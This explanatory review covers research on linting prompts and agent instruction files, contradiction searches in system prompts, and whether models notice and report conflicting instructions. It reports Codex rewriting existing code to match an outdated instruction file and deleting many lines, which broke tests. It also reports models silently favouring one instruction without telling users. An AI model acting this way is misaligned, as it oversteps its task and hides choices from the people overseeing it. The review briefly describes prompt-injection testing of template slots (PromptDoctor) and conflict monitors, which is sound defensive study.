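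The number of long sentences correlated almost perfectly with prompt length (0.99), so the long-sentence rule added almost no information beyond a word count. This is partly because prompts are full of lists and code, which a program written for prose can't reliably divide into sentences. PromptLint's rule for passwords and other secrets flagged four prompts, all wrongly, because they discussed how to handle access tokens but contained no credentials.

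*λ_A* (2026), which includes a linter for the structured files that configure agents, shows the gap between test results and real use most clearly. The linter found all 42 planted defects and raised no false alarms on 10 sound files. On real files from GitHub, its estimated precision was 54%. The rule for an empty system prompt was right in only 11 of 28 cases, because many projects keep the prompt in their Python code, which the linter didn't read. A perfect score on planted defects is therefore weak evidence of how well a linter will work on projects its designers haven't seen. The false alarms about empty prompts also show why a checker needs access to the files around an instruction.

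### Six smells in instruction files

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a survey of faults in working instruction files. The researchers compiled a list of six smells from 14 articles of advice, mostly by companies and experienced developers, then looked for them in 39 AGENTS.md files and 61 CLAUDE.md files from 100 popular open-source projects.

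Two of the smells have a fixed threshold. For the other four, the researchers gave each file to a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a separate prompt for each smell. One author then reviewed what the model flagged.

| Smell | What it means | Detection | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats rules that a code linter enforces | Model | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file is too long | 200 lines or more | 42 | No precision given |
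| Skill leakage | Includes instructions that only a few tasks need | Model | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | Model | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has revised the file since its creation | Only one recorded version | 24 | No precision given |
| Blind reference | Names a document without explaining its purpose | Model | 16 | 14 |

The paper's headline percentages were calculated before review. Its summary reports lint leakage in 62% of files and skill leakage in 35%, but the reviewer confirmed 58 and 29 cases, respectively. The difference is largest for conflicting instructions, where 12 of the 28 warnings were false. Only one person did the review, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed.

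The researchers didn't measure recall. Nobody searched the other 72 files for contradictions the model had missed, so 16 in 100 may be well below the true number. The confirmed cases include a plain contradiction in the Inkline project, where one section puts components in `packages/ui/components` and another directs the agent to create them in `packages/components`.

Most of these smells waste tokens or clutter the file more than they cause wrong behaviour. If a file repeats a formatting rule, for example, the agent still formats the code correctly. The strong result for lint leakage needs some care, because the model received the instruction file but not the project's linter settings. It could therefore judge only whether a linter might enforce a rule, not whether this project's linter did. Dos Santos and colleagues are encouraged that Google's `adk-python` project later removed a style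 guide they had flagged. However, the maintainers moved it into a skill file, which suggests that they still wanted agents to read it.

The two thresholds are easy to apply but crude. A file with a single recorded version may still be correct, and the study didn't test whether agents do worse with 200 lines than with 190. Length may be a useful warning sign for contradictions, though. Of the files with conflicting instructions, 81% were over the length limit, compared with 42% of all files. The evidence is weak because only 16 conflicts were confirmed, but the link makes sense, since a longer file has more pairs of rules that can conflict.

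### Dead references

A dead reference is a mention of something that no longer exists, like the missing file in R4. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched for them with DOCER, an existing tool for checking project documentation. They left its rules unchanged to see how well an old method would carry over to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and similar files. For each file, the check works like this:

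1. Extract every word that looks like the name of a function, file, constant or other piece of code.
2. Search for each name in the project's code as it stood when the instruction file first appeared.
3. Search again in the current code.
4. Flag a name that was present the first time and is absent now. Discard a name that was absent both times, since it was probably never a reference to code.

The researchers applied this to 612 files from 356 randomly chosen projects. Of 18,048 names that were in the code at the start, 230 (1.27%) had since disappeared. These were spread over 82 projects, so 23.0% of projects had at least one stale reference, which is the study's main figure. Among the genuine cases, one project's file named a function, `runDAGs`, that the developers had apparently renamed, and another project's file named a conversion script that no longer existed.

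The 23% figure is also based on warnings, not confirmed defects. One author inspected 50 of the 230 warnings and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 unclear. The false ones were mostly common words that happened to have appeared in the code at some point. Half or more of the affected projects had only one warning, so one false alarm was often enough to count a project as affected. If every affected project had only one, the true share would be closer to 15%.

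The check also misses real cases, which lowers its count. It considers only names that were in the code when the instruction file first appeared, so it can't detect references that were added later and have since gone stale. It also discards references that were wrong from the start, along with the noise. Treude and Baltes therefore treat 23% as a sign that the method works, not as a measure of how common the problem is. A team could improve on the method by checking every file path against the project's current folders.

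Some outdated instructions refer to things that no longer exist, while others refer to things that still exist but have changed. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives an example of each from well-known projects. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex project contained an instruction to update a document that had already been deleted. A search for the file would have caught that. At Supabase, a database company, a skill file for agents listed a dashboard's version of the React library as 18 for 13 days, although the team had moved to version 19. The project still used React, so a linter would have had to compare the version number with the project's list of dependencies to catch the error.

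The instruction "Use print() for progress messages" is even harder to check. If the team has switched to a logging library, the instruction is wrong, but an existence check will never flag it because `print` is part of Python. Agents usually obey such instructions, as a later section describes, so failing to catch outdated ones does real damage.

A linter can at least flag text that is likely to go out of date. Patsakis and colleagues counted dates, web addresses, version numbers and model names in system prompts, and found 922 in the prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent. Most were repeats, and the 753 mentions of models used only 15 different names. A maintainer would probably not read 922 warnings, but a list of 15 names to check at each release is useful.

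### Faults with no suspicious wording

A prompt can be clearly worded and still be defective. An earlier study, *An Empirically-grounded tool for Automatic Prompt Linting and Repair* (Rzig, Paul and colleagues, 2025), examined 2,173 prompts that developers had written into open-source programs. Many such prompts have slots that the program fills in later. One example tells the model to answer a question as "Pr. Vivian", using whatever text the program inserts at `{context}`. A pattern for vague words would flag little in this prompt, but the inserted text can contain commands that the model may follow, a problem called *prompt injection*.

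The researchers' tool, PromptDoctor, is a linter in a looser sense than agnix or promptproof, because it uses language models to fill the slots with plausible text, then attacks the completed prompt and examines the responses. It found that 10.75% of the prompts were vulnerable to injection and 3.46% were prone to produce biased answers. Those rates apply to the models of the time, and neither fault is among the four kinds of defect in the refund example. A fixed rule could flag every slot that accepts outside text, but if slots are as common as the study suggests, most of its warnings would be about prompts that withstood the attacks. PromptDoctor also rewrote the vulnerable prompts and protected 41.8% of them.

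## How are contradictions found in a long system prompt?

A checker usually splits the prompt into separate rules, compares them two at a time, and judges whether an agent could obey both. Language models do this for little money and find real conflicts, but they also flag many pairs that are compatible. Comparing rules in pairs also misses conflicts that arise only when three or more rules are combined.

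### Kinds of clash

For their tests of instruction priority, Zhang and colleagues counted two instructions as conflicting only if an agent could not satisfy both, such as "Respond in English" and "Respond in French." They excluded instructions too vague to have a clear opposite. Most conflicts in a long prompt are less obvious than the pairs they used.

| Kind | Example from the online shop | What can go wrong |
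|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | "Always copy the manager on refund emails" and "Never copy the manager on refund emails" | The agent breaks a rule with every refund email |
| Overlap in different wording | "Keep replies short" and "Answer customers in five sentences or fewer" | Someone changes one rule and forgets the other |
| Unclear priority | "Follow the brand guide" and "Match the customer's tone" | Nothing settles which rule wins when they diverge |
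| Conditional clash | R1 (always confirm a refund) and R2 (refund eligible orders under £50 without asking) | The rules work together until such an order arrives |

Barke and Murali give another example of a conditional clash, a workflow that lets an agent both return and exchange the same item, with no condition for when each action applies.

Overlapping instructions may impair a model's performance even when they don't conflict. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on short programming tasks with several sets of instructions. The model solved 82.3% of the tasks with a single skill file, 71.6% when the instructions contained incompatible rules, and 75.8% when they only repeated one another.

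When priority is unclear, the order of the instructions can determine which one a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight (downloadable) models. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. This suggests that the shop's agent would probably ask before giving a £30 refund, simply because R1 comes first. Zhang and colleagues' tie-breaking rule would give the opposite result.

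### How an exception removes a contradiction

The manager can repair R1 and R2 by adding an exception: "Always get the customer's confirmation before a refund, except for eligible orders under £50." Every order now falls under one rule or the other.

The manager could instead keep both rules and add "If these rules conflict, follow R1." This also removes the contradiction, but because R1 covers every refund, R2's permission to skip the question would never apply. A useful checker would flag this, since the manager presumably wrote R2 for a reason.

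Sometimes the text already states the exception and the checker overlooks it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues describe two spreadsheet skills, one recommending a library called `openpyxl` for editing formulas and the other allowing only Python's standard library for auditing workbooks. A checker that ignores the words "editing" and "auditing" will report a contradiction, even though the two rules cover different tasks. SkillFusion, a tool that merges skill files, therefore records when each rule applies. If two rules do conflict, it writes a condition that selects one of them, or states a priority if it can't find a reliable condition.

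### Three rules can clash when no two do

Suppose the shop's file contained these rules:

- Pay every eligible refund on the day the customer asks.
- Pay a refund only after a manager has approved it.
- Managers approve refunds only on Mondays.

Any two of the instructions are compatible. The first two work together if a manager approves the refund the same day, the last two if the customer can wait, and the first and third if refunds don't need approval. But the agent can't follow all three when an eligible request arrives on a Tuesday.

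*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that checking statements in pairs is not enough, in general, to find contradictions. Its example has three quantities, *A*, *B* and *C*, each either 0 or 1. Suppose that *A* differs from *B*, *B* differs from *C*, and *C* differs from *A*. Any two of these statements can be true together. But the first two make *A* and *C* both the opposite of *B*, so *A* equals *C*, which contradicts the third.

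Checking every group of three passages soon takes a lot of computation. A prompt with 56 passages has 1,540 pairs but 27,720 groups of three, and a conflict might appear only when four passages are read together. A logic solver can test a whole set of rules together, as a later section explains, but only after someone has translated them into logic.

### How Arbiter searches a prompt

The most detailed public account of a contradiction search is Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, which appeared in March and in a corrected version in October. Mason examined the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Arbiter combines two separate searches. The first, which Mason ran only on Claude Code's prompt, has four steps:

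1. Cut the prompt into blocks, each a continuous passage with one job. Version 2.1.50 of Claude Code's prompt gave 56 blocks.
2. Label each block by its scope, meaning the subject or activity it covers, and by whether it commands, forbids, advises or only informs.
3. Use the labels to discard pairs that are unlikely to interfere. A rule about emoji and a rule about searching files, for example, have no subject in common.
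4. Apply five rules for recognising interference to the remaining pairs. A command and a prohibition that cover the same action would be a likely direct contradiction.

Without the third step, comparing every block with every block under five rules takes

56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks.

That figure counts each pair in both orders and also compares each block with itself. If order doesn't matter, the number is

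(56 × 55 ÷ 2) × 5 = 7,700 checks.

Filtering reduces the number of checks to between 100 and 200. This matters more as prompts grow, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of blocks. Doubling the prompt to 112 blocks would raise the number of checks without filtering about fourfold, to 31,080.

In the second search, a model reads the whole prompt and notes anything "interesting", a word Mason left vague on purpose. The next model receives those notes and is told to look elsewhere and not repeat them. Each model also votes on whether another model should read the prompt. The search of Claude Code's prompt ended after three consecutive votes to stop, and the searches of the other two prompts ended after one. This method can in principle find problems that no rule describes, including conflicts among three or more passages.

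### What Arbiter found

Mason labelled 21 patterns of interference in Claude Code's prompt: four direct contradictions, 13 overlaps, two cases of unclear priority and two hidden dependencies between rules. Fourteen were minor. For instance, the instruction to read a file before editing it appeared twice, the second time in the description of the editing tool.

The four direct contradictions all come from one disagreement about the agent's to-do list tool. The prompt contained two instructions to use the tool and two bans on it, one for when the agent was committing code (saving a set of changes to the project's history) and one for when it was preparing a pull request (a proposal to merge changes). Pairing each instruction with each ban gives four contradictions. Mason rated all four critical, which on Arbiter's scale means they are certain to cause incorrect behaviour. But a ban that applies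 only during commits could easily be an exception to a general rule, like the shop's exception for small orders.

A later experiment by Mason casts doubt on the rating. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) tested models on instructions from the same 56 blocks. With the English prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on keeping the to-do tool out of commits, and Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 0.00. Each test had only three trials, but Haiku's score shows that the contradiction doesn't always cause failure.

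Deleting one side of a contradiction may not help. When Mason removed the repeated instruction to use the to-do tool, which was one side of two "critical" contradictions, Haiku's average score across all 22 tests fell by 0.09. A prompt's author should probably keep both rules and state the exception.

The free readers reported 152 findings: 116 for Claude Code, 21 for Gemini CLI and 15 for Codex. These totals can't be used to compare the prompts, because ten models read Claude Code's prompt, three read Gemini CLI's and two read Codex's. The recorded model fees came to $0.27, excluding one model that Mason used through a subscription. The fees matter less than the time a person needs to judge 152 findings.

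One finding was that Gemini CLI's prompt required the agent to explain every tool call in one sentence, but also to keep its output under three lines and avoid "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason considers it impossible to obey both rules in a task with several tool calls. However, if the line limit applies to each message rather than to the whole task, the agent could stay under it by putting one explanation in each message. Mason assembled this prompt from Gemini CLI's source code with every optional feature switched on, so it may combine passages that few users receive together.

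### The case of the lost preferences

Arbiter found that Gemini CLI would lose preferences users had asked it to save. A tool called `save_memory` stored these preferences, such as a favourite programming language. When a conversation grew too long, another part of the program compressed it into a summary with fixed fields. One of the models flagged that no field was reserved for saved preferences. Mason concluded that any saved preference was "structurally guaranteed to be deleted" during compression, although each part worked correctly alone.

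Google's documentation suggests instead that a saved preference would survive when Gemini CLI compressed the conversation. According to *Memory Tool (`save_memory`)*, the tool wrote each preference to a file named GEMINI.md in the user's home directory. The program sent such files to the model with every prompt, according to *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*, and a copy of that page from October 2025 has the same description.

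By early March 2026, the summary also had a field for "constraints, preferences, or technical rules established by the user", according to the compression prompt reproduced in *Gemini CLI — Context Compression* by the GitHub user sam-saffron-jarvis. But if the program read GEMINI.md only when a session began, a preference saved halfway through could still disappear from the summary until the next session.

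Mason treats a bug that Google had already fixed as partial support for the finding. But that bug made compression run in an endless loop, and the fix is not evidence that preferences were lost.

The model had read the prompt but not the code that supplied the saved file, so it wrongly treated a missing field as missing information. Similarly, the linter in *λ_A* had a precision of about 50% when it read only the configuration files, and at least 96% when it also read the Python code around them.

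### How accurate is the search?

Arbiter's results don't show how accurate its rules or its free reading are. Mason's 21 hand-labelled patterns are both the answer key and the reported result, so there is no independent list to score the rules against. Mason also didn't record which of the 152 free-reading findings were right.

The first version of the paper said that using several models guarded against invented findings because the models could confirm one another. The October correction withdrew this claim because each model had instructions not to repeat earlier findings, so they couldn't agree. The same instruction, rather than differences between the models, may explain why they reported different kinds of problem. Running one model ten times would help to separate these explanations, and Mason estimates that it would cost less than a dollar, but the corrected paper doesn't include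 that test.

The votes to stop are also weak evidence that the models had found everything. The last three models to read Claude Code's prompt all voted to stop, but the second of them had just reported 14 new findings.

*SkillFusion* has better evidence, although it comes from skill files rather than a system prompt. Huang, Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which pairs of rules to examine. The first was a strict filter that kept only pairs with the same type, such as two formatting rules, and overlapping scopes. The second also reconsidered some rejected pairs, for example when a label was uncertain or the wording was similar. The third examined every pair. The researchers counted how many of 5,216 pairs each method examined, then measured accuracy on 300 other pairs that people had judged, 60 of which were incompatible.

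| Search | Pairs examined | Conflicts found (of 60) | False alarms (of 240 compatible pairs) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 612 | 36 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Filter with a second look | 1,184 | 50 | 9 | 1.8 |
| No filter | 5,216 | 55 | 24 | 7.6 |

The strict filter missed 24 conflicts, mostly because of how it labeled rules. It gave a rule the wrong type in eight cases and misrecorded when a rule applied in six. Another five conflicts were between rules of different types, which the filter never compared. Arbiter's filter discards almost all pairs of rules and could miss conflicts in the same way, but nobody has measured how many it misses.

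Even the second search would produce many false alarms on an ordinary prompt, because real conflicts are probably much rarer than in the test, where a fifth of the pairs were incompatible. If 10 of the 1,540 pairs in a 56-block prompt conflicted, the search would find about eight of them and raise about 57 false alarms at the rates in the table. The number of false alarms could be lower if the compatible pairs in the test were unusually confusing, or if a newer model replaced DeepSeek-V3.2, the 2025 model that SkillFusion used.

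False alarms do more harm when the tool rewrites the text than when it only reports problems. SkillFusion's merged file kept only 72% of the original rules without a filter, compared with 90% using the filter with a second look. A linter that leaves the decision to the author avoids this damage but takes more of the author's time.

Contradictions are only part of what goes wrong when instructions accumulate. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) tested agents with two clashing skill files. Most of the requirements the agents failed to meet did not conflict with anything in the other file, so a perfect search for contradictions would not have flagged them.

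### Can a model audit its own instructions?

Mason argues that "the agent that resolves the conflict cannot be the agent that detects ...". A model working on a task has to act even when two rules conflict, so it picks one and continues. According to Mason, this habit also prevents the model from recognising conflicts.

This is partly true of a model in the middle of a task. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, models rarely mentioned a conflict. But the same model might still find the conflict if its job were to look for one. In Arbiter, for example, the first free reader of Claude Code's prompt was Claude Opus 4.6, from the family of models that Claude Code runs on. It reported 21 findings, and Mason lists structural contradictions among the things it tended to notice.

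It seems useful to separate finding conflicts from doing the user's task. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) includes a monitoring prompt built on this idea, which instructs the model to compare the latest message with earlier, higher-priority instructions and report any conflict without carrying out the user's task.

Even when auditing is a separate job, a model might overlook the same faults in instructions that it overlooked when writing them. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, examined this risk in a working system of seven Claude agents that handle software tickets. Claude had both written and audited their instructions, which filled 7,152 lines in eight files. Over nine rounds of checking and repair, it found 51 defects, mostly stale references, outdated version numbers and other inconsistencies. Claude could therefore find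 faults in text from its own model family, but the count doesn't include any defects it missed.

To investigate that, Calboreanu planted five defects in a separate 114-line set of instructions and had models from four companies audit it three times each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed one defect in one run, and Grok 4.3 missed another in all three. These results are a modest reason to add an auditing model from another company, but no reason to exclude the model that will follow the instructions. The test used only five defects, and checkers can perform better on planted defects than on real ones, as the results for λ_A's linter showed.

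In the working system, what the auditor could read at once seems to have mattered more than who built it. Claude read one file at a time during the first two rounds. It found all five mismatches in the data passed between agents only after it began comparing files. In one mismatch, an agent wrote a field called `priority_score` while the next agent expected `fix_priority`. Each file was consistent by itself, so the fault couldn't be found by reading either one alone.

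Repairs also created new defects. Removing a setting in the fifth round made an entry in the change history false, which Claude found in the sixth. Calboreanu stopped after one round with no findings but recommends waiting for two such rounds, because a model's results vary between runs. The evidence is limited because Calboreanu classified the defects alone, works for a company with commercial rights to products based on the system, and didn't test whether the repairs improved the agents' work.

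Mason recorded 49 Claude Code sessions and found that, within one version, the vendor's system prompt changed only in details such as the date and the current folder. One thorough audit per release would therefore cover the vendor's text. But a team's instruction files can change with any edit to the project, and each change can introduce a conflict with a rule that the vendor has already checked.

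## Do models notice conflicting instructions, and do they say so?

Good models find most conflicts when someone asks them to look. They mention far fewer while working on a task, and an agent that does mention a conflict may still follow the wrong instruction.

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks for a £30 refund, so R1 requires the agent to ask for confirmation and R2 forbids it. The manager can test whether the model *finds* the conflict by pasting both rules into a chat and asking whether they conflict. This doesn't test whether the agent would *report* the conflict unprompted while serving the customer, or *act* suitably, perhaps by holding the refund until the manager decides. A model can do well at finding conflicts and badly at reporting or acting on them.

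### Finding a conflict when asked

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 requests for emails, plans, stories and similar texts. GPT-4o expanded each request with requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. It then wrote requirements that contradicted these, and human annotators corrected the results.

The benchmark has nine kinds of conflict. Six are between requirements of the same type, such as "exactly five sentences" and "at least 10 sentences". The other three are between requirements of different types, such as a ban on the word "unforgettable" and a required opening phrase that contains it. Adding one contradictory requirement to the end of a request produced 864 cases with one conflict each.

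Eighteen models answered yes or no to whether a request contained a conflict. He and colleagues scored them on nine sets, one for each kind of conflict, which combined the 100 clean requests with 70 to 100 conflicting ones. Their measure, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. On a set with equal numbers of clean and conflicting requests, a checker that flags every request as conflicting has 50% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 66.7%. That is a better baseline than the one the paper uses, random guessing, which scores only about 50%. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 67.1%, so it was barely more useful than a checker that flags everything.

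DeepSeek-R1 had the best average F1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the second best. They made different kinds of mistake, however. Every set contains the same 100 clean requests, so the published scores imply the following counts:

| Model | Average F1 (%) | Conflicts found (of 864) | False alarms (of 100 clean requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5 | 794 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3 | 852 | 26 |
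| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6 | 742 | 9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only 12 conflicts but flagged a quarter of the requests that had none. It would suit an author for whom missing a conflict is a serious problem, while DeepSeek-R1 would suit one with little time to read warnings.

He and colleagues conclude that conflicts across types are harder to find than conflicts within one type. This was true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose F1 was 92.7% within types and 74.6% across them. By the same calculation, it found only 47 of the 100 clashes between a keyword rule and a required phrase, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 found all 100. The newer model's F1 was still slightly lower across types (86.3% against 87.7%), but only because two of the cross-type sets contain fewer conflicts, which lowers F1 even if the model is just as accurate. It found about 99% of the conflicts in both groups.

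These conflicts were fairly easy to notice. The requests averaged 139 words, and the annotators rewrote any conflict that a reader could dispute, such as one between "150–200 words" and "brief". R1 and R2 are harder because they conflict only on some orders, and two such rules may be thousands of words apart in a system prompt.

### Reporting a conflict unprompted

He and colleagues also gave conflicting requests to six models as ordinary writing tasks, without asking about conflicts. GPT-4o sorted the 3,600 replies by whether they acknowledged the conflict, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o itself answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best but alerted the user in only 45% of cases. It asked which requirement to follow in 36%, and in the other 9% it made the choice itself and said so.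 DeepSeek-R1, the best detector by F1, mostly answered without mentioning the conflict.

Some models acknowledged problems more often when a request contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of replies to requests with one or two conflicts and in 64% of replies to requests with five or six. A model is therefore more likely to answer without mentioning the problem when a prompt has a single serious contradiction than when it has many conflicts.

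Telling the models to check for conflicts before responding made them ask for clarification much more often. On requests with one conflict, GPT-4o's rate rose from 1% to 96%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 7% to 82%. But GPT-4o also asked needless questions on 40% of requests without conflicts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 28%. A customer-service agent given this instruction would annoy many customers with such questions.

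*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) also shows a gap between finding a conflict and reporting it. Five small and mid-sized models received a system prompt with two opposing roles of equal standing, such as buyer and seller. When asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied together, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of replies. When answering ordinary questions in those roles, they stated the conflict in 22% of replies, hinted at some tension in 36% and gave no sign of it in 42%. Because the direct question pointed to the two roles, the 72% doesn't show that the models would have found the conflict on their own.

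Answers that don't mention the conflict can also favor one side without readers noticing. Of the replies that looked like a compromise between buyer and seller, 62% leaned towards the buyer. Two of the five models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models. The newest of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, pointed out the conflict without being asked most often.

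In Laddha and colleagues' tests, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. They identified flags and hedges by searching for keywords, which would miss unusual phrasing, but the true rate is probably still low.

An instruction writer also can't reliably predict which instruction a model will follow when it doesn't mention the conflict. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, models usually favoured the first of two conflicting lines in a message. But in He and colleagues' tests, which used older models and longer requests, models were more likely to follow a requirement if it came later.

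### When the instruction file is out of date

Coding agents often face a conflict between a written rule and the code it is supposed to describe. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, built projects in which a written engineering standard required one practice and the working code did the opposite. In all 39 trials, agents followed the written standard on every decision where the two conflicted, even when it required worse code, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

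A further experiment measured how a bad standard affects the code agents write. Agents wrote the better form of code every time when they had a correct standard, 33% of the time when they had no standard and only the existing code to learn from, and never when the standard required the worse form. In these projects, deleting the outdated standard would have been better than leaving it in place.

Xu and Wu tested whether agents notice such conflicts. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention, such as `print`, and all the existing code used another, such as a logging library. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, and each kind also appeared with the two conventions swapped, so a model's preferences couldn't explain the overall result.

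Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol, added a feature to each project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

| Result | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
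| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that named the conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of choices across both agents followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With the sentence added, the share that followed the code rose to 91.4%.

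Claude Code noticed and named the conflict in 79 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed CLAUDE.md. One reply listed existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. These replies count against Mason's argument, from the work on Arbiter, that an agent which resolves a conflict can't also detect it.

Claude Code's behaviour is defensible. A new employee might also obey the written rule, mention the discrepancy and leave the decision to the team. If someone reads the reply, the team can correct the file after one badly matched feature.

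Codex did more damage. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In the other 60, it followed the file without comment and every test passed, so a developer relying on the tests would not have noticed a problem.

### Does the instruction hierarchy explain it?

Xu and Wu think an outdated line in the instruction file keeps the authority of an instruction, while the code that contradicts it has none. The file arrives in a user message, but the code reaches the model only as tool output, which ranks below instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. On this account, the extra sentence works because it also arrives as an instruction and covers this kind of disagreement.

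The account predicts that agents will follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence giving the code priority will reverse the result. Both predictions held. But a simpler explanation makes the same predictions. "Use `print`" is the only request the agent has to follow, because a module that uses logging isn't a request, however the agent's developers rank tool output.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by delivering the same rule as tool output, or by pasting the existing code into the user's message. Xu and Wu did neither. Mohammadi and colleagues had left open whether the agent followed the written standard because of its authority, because it was prose rather than code, or because of the order in which the agent read things. Xu and Wu's results fit the authority explanation but don't rule out the other two.

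Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, provide evidence that wording matters as well as rank. They asked agents to extend a web application whose existing code all followed one convention, and used the task description to steer them towards the opposite one. A written rule with stated priority over the existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 runs. A sample of code in the desired style, with no stated priority, succeeded in 38 of 60. Both were in the user's request, so a difference in rank can't explain the gap.

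Hierarchy alone doesn't explain two other results. Claude Code followed Xu and Wu's outdated files in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration, although it received those lines in the same way as the rest of the files. In Laddha and colleagues' tests on choosing tools and writing files, every model followed a policy less often when the policy came first in the system or developer message than when the same text was in a labelled user message. None of those models was the one behind Claude Code or Codex.

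The extra sentence also combines an order of precedence with a request for a report, and Xu and Wu didn't test either part alone. The request alone may explain why Codex named the conflict in 80 runs instead of 2. It could also have made the agents compare the file with the code more carefully.

In all 40 projects, the instruction file was out of date relative to the code, but a file can also describe a convention the code hasn't adopted yet. If a team decides to move from `print` to logging and writes the new rule before changing any code, an agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might keep using `print`. Zhu and colleagues found that agents switched to a new convention in 117 of 120 runs on open-source projects when the instruction file contained a rule for it, and in none of 120 runs without the rule. Neither experiment combined such a rule with a general instruction to prefer existing code.

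### When the prompt says which rule wins

Xu and Wu's explicit priority sentence worked well, but it had to settle only one kind of conflict. Zhang and colleagues' April 2026 benchmark of numbered priorities uses longer lists of rules. Each prompt in its 427 coding tasks has 12 style rules in four groups. One group might contain rules for two-space, four-space and tab indentation. Each prompt includes the instruction that the rule with the lower number wins. The other 426 tasks come from instructions for 46 existing agents, with about 13 rules in force at once.

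Models were therefore told in advance that rules might conflict and how to resolve the conflicts, but they still had to find each conflict and apply the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7% of tasks correct, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4%.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are, because a single broken rule fails the whole task. A model that obeyed each of 13 rules 93% of the time, independently, would pass only about 39% of tasks. Human checks of the benchmark also suggest a perfect model might score only about 80%. But all-or-nothing scoring suits agents, since resolving one rule wrongly can lead an agent to issue a refund the shop didn't want to give.

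A comparison within the coding tasks better measures how much conflicts reduce accuracy. One version had six ranked rules and no conflicts, and the other had 12 rules and up to 11 conflicts, but the number of rules to obey was the same in both. With the conflicts, accuracy was 24.1 percentage points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.8 points lower for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model.

Reasoning through the conflicts helped. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at its high reasoning setting. With reasoning switched off, Claude models wrote out how they would resolve each conflict before writing any code. At the low reasoning setting, they stopped doing this in their replies, and their scores fell.

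The researchers also tested a different labelling scheme, in which the instruction with the higher number takes priority. When they changed the numbers slightly without changing their order, GPT-5.4's result flipped on 16.4% of the coding tasks, though some of those flips may be ordinary variation between runs. Newer models probably do better, but an author who can remove a conflict shouldn't rely on a priority label to manage it.

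### Who should receive the warning?

If something already settles which of two conflicting instructions takes priority, the agent should follow that one. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* describes a test in which the system prompt allowed only English and the user asked for French. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, but in no cases when eight exchanges separated them. Yet when asked separately whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right.

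The paper's monitoring prompt relies on this ability. A second copy of the model runs the prompt while the first drafts the answer. If the second copy finds a conflict, the harness discards the draft, adds a warning and starts again. The monitors caught at least 98% of 541 conflicts over the form of an answer. They gave needless warnings on 0.2% of compatible requests with Gemma 4, 2.4% with GPT-5.3 and 12.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A slower monitor, which reviews the finished draft, cut rule violations by 81% to 99%.

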